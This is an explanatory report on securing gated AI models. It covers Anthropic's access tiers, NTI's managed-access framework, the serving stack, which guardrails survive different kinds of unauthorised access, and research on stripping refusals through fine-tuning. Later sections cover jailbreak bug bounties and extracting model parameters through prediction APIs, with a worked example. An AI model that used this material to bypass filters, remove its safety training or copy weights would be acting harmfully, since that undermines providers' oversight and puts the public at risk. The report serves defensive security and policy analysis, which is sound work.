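# Penetration testing of gated AI models: protecting served models against extraction and the removal of safety guardrails

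## Gated models and the systems that serve them

A gated AI model is one that its provider offers only to approved users, because the abilities that make it useful could also help someone attack computer networks or design a pathogen. These users normally send requests over a network to machines the provider controls and get answers back, without ever receiving the model itself. Penetration testing of gated models means attacking those machines with permission, to find out whether an outsider could break in and use the model without its safeguards, or steal it.

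A dual-use model can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them. A model's weights are the millions to trillions of numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has the weights and the program code can run the model, alter it and pass it on. An endpoint is a network address where a model accepts requests and returns outputs. Other software communicates with it through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands. Under gated access, only approved users may use a model, usually through an API. A guardrail is any measure against misuse, either inside the model or around it.

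### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans for a general release. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, all previously unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The totals are Anthropic's own, though it also reports that maintainers have since patched the flaws it described as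 examples.

Until patches are out, a tool like this is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The company said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before releasing the model more widely. Meanwhile, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected models of similar ability to spread before long, so it gated the model partly to give defenders a head start.

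It has since grown into a standing system. The current version, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes, is open to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Security teams apply under the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which since October 2026 has had three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. Individuals as well as organisations can apply.
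- Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission, and allows up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access allows up to 25 users, for testing things like power grids and the systems that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews each of these applications together with the US government.

An individual applicant must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number. Organisations must also vouch for their own security, which for the upper two tiers includes, among other things, phishing-resistant logins, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks. Customers' security matters because the endpoint cannot distinguish an approved user from an intruder who holds that user's credentials. Outsiders have used valid credentials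 to reach Mythos Preview without permission.

### Biological design tools

The other main case for gating comes from biology. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition of biological design tools as AI systems that learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents. A tool that predicts how deadly or transmissible an emerging virus is can guide people making a vaccine, but it could also guide someone who wants to make a more dangerous virus.

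These tools differ from large language models in ways that matter for security. Many are small. RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein structures, has 130 million parameters (weights), and Moulange and colleagues estimate that training it cost about $10,000 in 2023 prices. At four bytes per parameter, its weights would fill about half a gigabyte, less than many films. Academic laboratories and start-ups build many of the tools, and they often lack the money and expertise to secure them as well as a large AI company could.

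Biologists also have a strong habit of publishing openly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open, and it found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how freely available it was. Gating is therefore still the exception in this field, and developers can't gate a model whose weights are already public.

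### NTI's managed access framework

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published the fullest proposal for who should get which kind of access to biological AI tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts the tools into four risk levels. Each level has one requirement for people who want the full model (code, training data and weights) and another for people who will use it through an interface.

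| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | All users | All users |
| 2, low | A broad model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity, but is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
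| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data on variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

A tool's level depends mainly on its potential for misuse. The level can rise if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello concede that no established method exists for assigning levels, and in their case studies developers assign them ad hoc with little guidance.

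The phrases in the table stand for particular checks, and each set adds to the ones before it. For an identifiable, legitimate user, the host automatically checks an email address or phone number and confirms a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason, the host verifies identity more firmly, for instance by video call or government ID, and looks for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the host examines the plans, perhaps by reading grant documents or calling someone else at the same institution. Even these checks are lighter than those already used by companies that make DNA to order, which often ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer when a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen's.

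OpenAI has a similar gate for biology. In *Trusted access for biology research*, it asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Carter and Butchello would ask for something similar from someone using a level 4 tool through an interface.

From level 2 upwards, the requirement for interface access is the same as the requirement for the full model one level below. The requirement is lower for interface access because a developer who hosts the model can monitor how people use it, keep the guardrails in place and cut off a user who behaves strangely. Carter and Butchello's interviewees pointed out that even counting a user's queries can reveal unusual use. Someone who has downloaded the full model can retrain it, remove built-in guardrails and share the result, and the developer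 cannot get it back.

An earlier version, Mythos 5, became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls. No one could have controlled access this way if users had already copied the model file to their own hard drives.

A second argument for the discount is fairness. An interface also serves researchers who lack the computers or skill to run a model themselves, and strict vetting tends to favour people at rich, well-known institutions. Google DeepMind already lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein structure model, through an interface, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights. Carter and Butchello note that such choices reflect commercial considerations as well as safety.

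The case for looser checks assumes that the interface is the only way in. An outsider who breaks into the server behind a level 4 tool gets what the framework reserves for scientists with a documented project, without passing any checks. Carter and Butchello mention that a hosting platform could help developers set cybersecurity requirements, but the framework itself is about vetting users. The looser checks are safe only if someone separately tests the servers.

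### The path of a request

The serving stack is everything between the user and the model, including the stored weights. An engineer at an approved bank might send a piece of the bank's software to a gated model and ask it to look for flaws.

The request arrives at a gateway, an internet-facing server that accepts the encrypted connection and blocks floods of traffic. The request carries a credential, such as an API key (a long secret string) or a short-lived token, which the system then uses to identify the customer and look up what that customer may do. At Anthropic, an approved customer's administrator assigns the access tier to particular roles or workspaces, so one team at the bank may have relaxed filters while the rest of the staff have the ordinary ones.

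An input filter then examines the text. The filter is often a classifier, a smaller model that estimates whether a request belongs to a restricted category. It can block the request, flag it or divert it. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the company's generally available model, divert requests for penetration testing or for code that exploits a flaw to one of the company's Opus models.

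A request that passes goes on to the inference server, the machine that runs the model. Its accelerators, specialised chips such as graphics processors, hold the weights in memory and compute the answer piece by piece. An output filter checks the answer on its way back to the bank. Finally, a log stores the exchange so that automated monitors and sometimes human reviewers can look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. Providers arrange these steps in different orders, and some filter an answer while the model is still producing it.

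The weights are held both in the storage from which the servers load them and in the accelerator memory of every server running the model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a set of controls from the US research institute, recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, keeping them off local devices and restricting access by role. An ordinary server still has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, so someone who controls the running machine may be able to read them. RAND has also graded the protection of weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5, with each level matched to a stronger class of attacker.

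Confidential computing is meant to close that gap with hardware that shields memory even from the machine's administrators. In a report with the security firm Pattern Labs, Anthropic describes a design in which data is readable only inside servers that can be verified as trustworthy, and lists securing model weights as one of the design's two main purposes.

Engineers reach the servers through separate management interfaces, which they use to load a new model, change a setting or restart a machine. Requests sent this way need not pass through the input and output filters, so penetration testers are very interested in these interfaces.

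### Who runs each part

Several companies are often involved in serving a gated model. *Security Model*, documentation from the AI developer Cohere, lists four parties to a typical hosted request. An infrastructure provider supplies the computers and the network, a serving layer loads and runs the model, a model provider supplies the weights, and a service operator combines these into a service. One firm may fill several of these roles. The infrastructure provider has the most access, because without confidential computing it can read anything in the host machine's memory.

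Participants could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own interface or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's service, Bedrock, runs models in deployment accounts, one for each model provider in each region. According to *Data protection*, from Amazon Web Services, the Bedrock team owns and operates those accounts and model providers cannot access them. Presumably, Anthropic's testers could not examine that part of the stack without Amazon's cooperation.

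Monitoring also varies by route. Anthropic's verification programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Bedrock does not yet support this, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer has to switch on data sharing with Anthropic. Anthropic also plans a scheme in which large customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Products built on Claude by other companies can enrol customers in the lower two tiers, which adds another firm's servers and staff to the path.

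Contractors that evaluate models, maintain servers or provide support may also hold accounts at any of these points. A diagram of the provider's own network therefore probably won't show a tester every way in.

### Guardrails inside the model and around it

Some guardrails are part of the model's weights. Developers train a language model to refuse certain requests, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The other guardrails are outside the model, where the provider runs filters, monitors logs and can ban accounts. Approved users can encounter both kinds. Anthropic warns members of its cyber programme that the model may still refuse permitted work and that the classifiers may block it.

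Much of a served model's protection comes from its outer guardrails. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, which is available to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted organisations, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An intruder who reached a server running Fable by a path without the filters would have something close to the access that vetted organisations get, perhaps with fewer restrictions, so the servers behind the public product need as much protection as those behind the gated one.

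Outer guardrails also depend on the user being unable to edit them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights and code, came with a safety filter that, as Moulange and colleagues point out, a user could disable by deleting one line. The user could not have done this if the filter had run on a provider's server. Filtering is also harder in biology, because a filter can compare a proposed molecule with known toxins but has less information for judging an entirely new design.

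Guardrails inside a model are copied along with its weights, but someone who has the weights may be able to weaken them by retraining the model. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across all domains of life, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on data from 110 such viruses. The altered model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Because the gain was modest, the omission may still have limited the model's ability. But the study shows that retraining can partly undo such an omission, and holding the weights is the surest way to be able to retrain a model.

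### Kinds of security test

A scanner is a program that automatically checks systems for known flaws and unsafe settings, such as outdated software or a management page with no password. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a defined set of systems, and it ends in a report of what worked. Without authorisation, the same attempt would be a crime. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams applying for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance.

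A red-team exercise is a longer authorised attack that pursues one goal, such as copying the weights, and also tests whether the defenders notice. An assumed-breach test skips the break-in and gives the tester a foothold, such as an ordinary employee's account, to find out what the inner defences stop.

A gated model can be the attacker in these tests as well as the target. Anthropic listed penetration testing among the tasks it expected its partners to use Mythos Preview for.

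Testing for jailbreaks examines how a model and its filters behave, not the infrastructure that serves them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its guardrails should have prevented, and the tester looks for one by using the endpoint much as any customer would. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the classifiers that block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test the model's cybersecurity safeguards, alongside automated testing by the firm Gray Swan, and it reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That result is useful evidence about the filters, but the testers could have got it even if a storage server holding the weights had been open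 to the whole internet.

When a provider announces that experts have red-teamed a model, that does not necessarily mean anyone attacked the servers, because the term is used in different ways. Moulange and colleagues use "red teaming" both for finding inputs that make a biological tool produce harmful designs and for trying to get past the restrictions on its weights. AI companies often use it only for testing a model with prompts.

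## What each kind of unauthorised access does to the guardrails

Someone who gets into a gated model's systems without permission may only be able to send prompts, or may be able to copy the weights. The harm depends on which guardrails still work and whether the provider can see and stop what the intruder is doing.

### Five kinds of access

The most limited kind of access is ordinary querying, in which an approved user sends requests to the endpoint with their own credentials. Every guardrail for that user's tier applies. The user can still misuse this access, for example by jailbreaking the model or trying to copy its behaviour from its answers.

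An intruder may instead send queries through a customer's account, using a stolen or shared credential. The provider's vetting of the customer gives no protection against the intruder, who also gets any relaxed filters that come with the customer's tier. The provider still logs every request, but it can cancel the credential only after someone notices that the requests aren't coming from the customer.

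Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own data. Customers never receive the weights, but the training can weaken the refusals in their version of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed GPT-4's trained protections in this way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a similar result for GPT-3.5 Turbo and argues that restricting the distribution of weights does not address the more fundamental weakness. This is a fair criticism of a policy that deals only with weights, but the provider of a hosted model can also inspect the training data, filter the altered model's answers, delete it, or decline to offer fine-tuning at all, none of which it can do with a copy that someone else holds.

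Unfiltered access means using a served model through a path where the guardrails around it are absent or switched off, such as a management interface that connects directly to the inference server. The model's trained refusals still apply, because the intruder can't change the weights. The provider can close the path after discovering it, but the requests may bypass its misuse monitors if those cover only the normal route.

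Full access means possessing the weights or having equivalent control over them. The guardrails around the model then no longer apply, and those inside it remain only if the holder leaves them intact.

| Kind of access | Guardrails inside the model | Guardrails around the model | Can the provider watch? | Can the provider revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | In place | In place | Yes | Yes, by closing the account |
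| Queries on someone else's account | In place | Filters in place at the customer's tier, but vetting bypassed | Yes, but the requests look like the customer's | Yes, once someone notices |
| Fine-tuning interface | Training can weaken refusals | In place | Yes, including the training data | Yes, by deleting the altered model |
| Unfiltered access | In place | Absent or switched off | Perhaps, through server and network logs | Yes, by closing the path |
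| Full access | The holder can weaken or remove them | None | No, once a copy is outside | No, once a copy is outside |

A provider that discovers unfiltered access can often end it the same day, but changing passwords and repairing servers will not disable a stolen copy of the weights.

### The case for protecting the weights

Protecting weights against skilled attackers costs a lot of money and slows down the people who work with them. The argument that it is worth the trouble has four premises:

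1. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without filters and retrain it.
2. The model's dangerous ability survives the removal of its refusals.
3. The model offers more to someone with bad intentions than openly available models do.
4. The thief can run it.

Stealing a model adds much to the danger of misuse only if all four conditions hold for it. For instance, a thief gains little from a model if an equally capable one is free to download. A rival company might want the weights for other reasons.

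### Running and retraining a stolen model

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) sorts safeguards into four types: limiting what a model can do, training it to refuse, controlling its inputs and outputs, and restricting who may use it. Only whoever runs the model can apply the last two, so a thief who runs it elsewhere does not have to defeat them.

Retraining a model is cheap compared with building one. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models decisions about releasing weights mathematically and assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the default safeguards from weights they hold.

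Some proposals would change this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes early work on encrypting a model's parameters so that the model runs only after authorised decryption. Nobody has yet demonstrated this at the scale of the leading models, so the premise is hard to dispute for now.

### What is left when the refusals are gone

A model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the answer. To measure how much refusals conceal, Dombrowski and colleagues tested each model in two families before and after removing its safeguards. Both families have public weights: Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

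To test knowledge they used WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but answering them takes knowledge related to weapons and attacks. To test willingness they generated 1,111 openly dangerous requests and had an AI grader judge whether the model complied. They then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

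A model that answered every quiz question correctly but refused every dangerous request would score 0. The table gives results for biology. The "after" figures come from models trained further on a small set of harmful examples. The products are calculated from the rounded scores.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Product, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 |
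| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.77 |

Accuracy hardly changed while compliance rose sharply in every model except the smallest Qwen, which had barely any refusals to remove. The same happened in cybersecurity, where the largest Llama scored 62% on the questions both before and after its refusals were removed, while its compliance with requests for help with attacks rose from 5% to 87%. The refusals had blocked access to knowledge the models still had, and the larger the model, the more knowledge they had blocked.

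Dombrowski and colleagues also tried further training on 1,000 harmless examples, many of which showed the model declining a harmful request. The largest Llama's compliance with harmful requests still rose from 3% to 77%. Someone who adapts a model for an innocent purpose can therefore accidentally weaken its refusals.

Removing safeguards through harmful training mostly lowered the quality of the models' answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the largest Llama lost only five. Removing them by editing the weights directly, without training, left quality almost unchanged in the models where this worked, but attempts on the 405-billion-parameter model did not produce a good result.

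These scores are an imperfect measure of real danger. Random guessing on WMDP would get a quarter of the questions right, so even a model with no relevant knowledge and no refusals would score about 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at truly dangerous questions than at the harmless ones standing in for them, in which case the product is too high. A correct multiple-choice answer also doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, and the evidence on whether models can do so is unsettled. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

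The models also had only ordinary safety training. Researchers have since tried to build refusals that are harder to remove, but progress has been slow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that "unlearning", training meant to erase hazardous knowledge, has tended to hide it instead, and that researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate how badly a model could behave after realistic tampering.

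### Restoring what training left out

If a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, the model has no hidden answers for a thief to uncover. The thief has to add the missing ability, and how hard that is depends on the kind of model.

The clearest failures come from Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left human viruses out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the 7-billion-parameter version predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and how deadly a virus is.

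For sequences they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next letter, so lower is better. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on some species from a group of related viruses and tested it on another species from the group. Within 0.72 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, perplexity on the held-out species fell to the level of the harmless DNA in the original training data. Predicting more distant relatives was much harder. When they held out a whole genus, the next rank up from species, longer training reduced perplexity by about 20% in one viral family and made no significant difference in another.

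For mutations, the researchers compared Evo 2's ranking of variants with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. After 28.9 chip-hours of fine-tuning, the average rose from 0.034 to 0.164. This is close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses, but that model was not very good either. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, puts the correlation at only around 0.2 and considers it far too low for reliable malicious use.

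Wei and colleagues also found useful signals in Evo 2 without retraining it. They fitted a linear probe, which is a simple statistical formula, to the model's internal activity. This gave a correlation of 0.159 for mutations and as much as 0.46 for the deadliness of influenza strains in mice. Evo 2 did 53% better on mutations and 77% better on deadliness than a Llama language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences, which implies that Llama reached about 0.10 and 0.26. The probing results are therefore less alarming than they first appear, because a model with no special knowledge of genomes achieved more than half of each correlation.

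In the experiment described earlier, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned a genome language model on 110 human viruses and tested it on 12 others. They also fine-tuned a control version on viruses that infect bacteria. Median perplexity on the 12 unseen viruses was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the version trained on human viruses. The difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

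The altered model scored 0.59 at identifying immune-evading variants of the COVID-19 virus, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A purpose-built tool scored 0.8, making it the better choice for this prediction alone. Black and colleagues caution that one fine-tuned model might serve many tasks they did not test, including generating new sequences.

The best evidence that omission can work comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the available text and some on text with documents related to biological threats removed. Their stricter filter discarded 8–10% of documents, and filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models had little of the targeted knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

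The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, but the filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. Safeguards added after training have usually failed within several hundred steps or fewer, so this was an improvement of more than tenfold. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, however, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

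The two sets of results probably differ because the models have to learn different things. The quiz in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments asks for particular facts, and a language model that has never read a fact often can't work it out from others. Evo 2 learns patterns, many of which are shared by related viruses, and its weaker recovery across genera fits this explanation. Scale may also matter, because a more capable model might infer more of what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it got about 50% on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 85% for the largest Llama.

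Leaving out dangerous abilities is of little use for a model like Mythos Preview, because approved users want it for its ability to find flaws in software. No developer would filter out the general coding skill that Anthropic credits for that ability, either. A developer could train a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for approved users, but the unfiltered weights would still need protection. Dangerous ability is therefore more likely to survive in gated models than the mixed evidence on filtering might suggest.

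### How far behind open models are

A stolen model is worth most to an attacker when nothing comparable is available for free. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better.

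That test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. The first is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of benchmark and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The second reason is that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. This is especially relevant here, because a gated model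 may be more capable than anything its maker sells to the general public.

Estimates for cyber abilities are in a similar range:

- AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the closed frontier. For earlier open models, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.
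- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the institute's findings, puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind as of October 2026.

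A model six months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. The same Epoch AI page describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new types of attack.

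In biology the advantage of a closed model can be smaller still. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on tests of hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological risk. Open models also refuse fewer dangerous prompts. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of 52 models with 542 expert-written prompts. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused less than half. SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if a capable and permissive open model is freely available.

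This goes too far if it means that guarding weights is pointless, since a few months can be enough to patch software that a new model has learned to attack. But it does mean that the benefit of guarding any one model runs out. Commey's model gives a way to put numbers on this. Suppose that an attacker finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, and that the model is worth q to them. The advantage they can expect to have left after t years is

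q × e^(−λt)

Commey uses this to compare releasing a model with withholding it, but it also applies to theft if λ includes only the attacker's other options. An average wait of four months corresponds to λ = 3, so about 37% of the advantage would remain after four months and 5% after a year. At 0.95, Commey's rate for sophisticated adversaries, about 39% would remain after a year. These results are rough because Commey chose 0.95 for illustration and a constant rate is a simplification.

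The calculation also depends on who ends up with the weights. A state agency may have other ways to get a similar model. Commey points out that opportunistic attackers usually have far fewer alternatives, so they gain almost the full value of a model when it becomes public. A thief who posts the weights online could therefore do more harm than one who keeps them.

Each model loses value over time, but a provider has to keep up its defences because it will keep releasing better ones. It could reasonably relax the protection of an old model once open models have matched it. Where specialised biological tools are already public, a gated model often adds no new ability, and restricting access to it then achieves very little.

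### The hardware a thief needs

Small biological tools are easy to store and run. RoseTTAFold's weights, for example, would fit on a cheap memory stick, and many laboratories have a computer that could run it.

A large language model needs much more. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 405-billion-parameter Llama on a single server with eight H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 in total. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights would take up 810 gigabytes and would not fit, so the team had to store them at lower precision. At one byte per parameter, they take up about 405 gigabytes. The team's standard toolkit uses two bytes and can handle only about 300 billion parameters on that server.

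A thief does not need a data centre to run a model of that size, because anyone with the money can rent a server of this kind by the hour. The leading closed models may be larger, though their developers generally don't publish their sizes. To run one, a thief might need several connected servers and the skill to make them work together. Without the provider's serving code, they might also have to reconstruct parts of the model's design before they could use the weights. Commey allows for this by counting an actor as having access only once it also has whatever else the model requires, and gives the example of Kimi K3, an open model that needs a lot of computing power.

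Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. This gives a would-be thief with modest hardware a reason to wait for a newer, smaller model. A stolen model doesn't become any easier to run, because it stays the same size.

Hardware requirements therefore rule out casual thieves more than serious ones. A group capable of stealing weights from a well-defended company can probably afford to rent a few servers. Serving the model to thousands of people would take more hardware, and a thief might not be able to do it without attracting attention.

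### The objection from jailbreaks

For someone who wants one forbidden answer, breaking into a server is often a waste of effort if a clever prompt can get past the guardrails. Dombrowski and colleagues list jailbreaks among the established ways around safeguards, and a jailbreak requires no stolen files or rented hardware.

However, a jailbreak works only while the provider keeps serving the model and fails to block the prompt. The provider has a record of each request, and can improve its filters or ban the account. Over three months of testing, SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts in SecureBio's tests after Google added API-level refusals, with no effect on harmless questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous prompts over the same period, so served guardrails can also get worse. SecureBio has not yet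 tested resistance to jailbreaks, but its results show that a provider can change the guardrails on a served model within three months, and no such change would reach a stolen copy.

An attacker who uses a model to break into a company's network may need it to work through thousands of steps, and each step that passes through the provider's systems is another chance for a filter to block it or a monitor to flag it. A user banned from an open commercial service may be able to sign up again under another name, but with gated access they would have to pass vetting again or obtain someone else's credentials.

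The objection is strongest when a provider's filters are weak and nobody reads its logs. A reliable jailbreak is then nearly as useful to an attacker as unfiltered access, and the provider would do better to fix the filters before paying for an elaborate test of its servers. But once the filters work, an attacker who can no longer get answers by prompting has more reason to look for access that bypasses them.

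## Copying a model through its interface

Extraction means using a served model's answers to copy its parameters or behaviour. It is possible because every answer carries some information about the weights that produced it. Extraction takes three forms: recovering exact parameters, learning facts about the architecture (such as the model's size), and training an imitation on the answers. An extractor needs only an account that can send queries, and doesn't have to break into a server or steal a weight file.

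How much a customer can learn from each query depends on the interface. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an interface may reveal the text of the answer, the probabilities of the most likely words, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and the response time.

### Solving for the parameters

For very simple models, a few answers reveal everything. Suppose that a provider offers a logistic model, a formula that turns measurements into a probability, to predict whether a protein will dissolve in water. It uses two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and three secret coefficients, w₁, w₂ and b. The model first calculates a score

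z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and then converts the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Anyone can reverse the conversion, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each probability that the interface returns therefore gives the user one linear equation, and three equations are enough to find three unknowns.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Score z | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
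| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5, so w₂ = −0.5 |

The user can now predict the model's answer to any query without sending it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that a user can recover a logistic model with d inputs from d + 1 answers, however much data its owner used to train it. Copying their test models took 41 queries on average and at most 113. They also copied two models on Amazon's commercial service, in 70 and 149 seconds, after training both themselves as stand-ins for a victim's.

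The method also worked on small neural networks, but the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to search for an approximate solution. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to get a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

One defence is to return only the verdict ("soluble") and withhold the probability. This slows extraction, but Tramèr and colleagues still copied several kinds of model to over 99% agreement, using up to 100 times as many queries.

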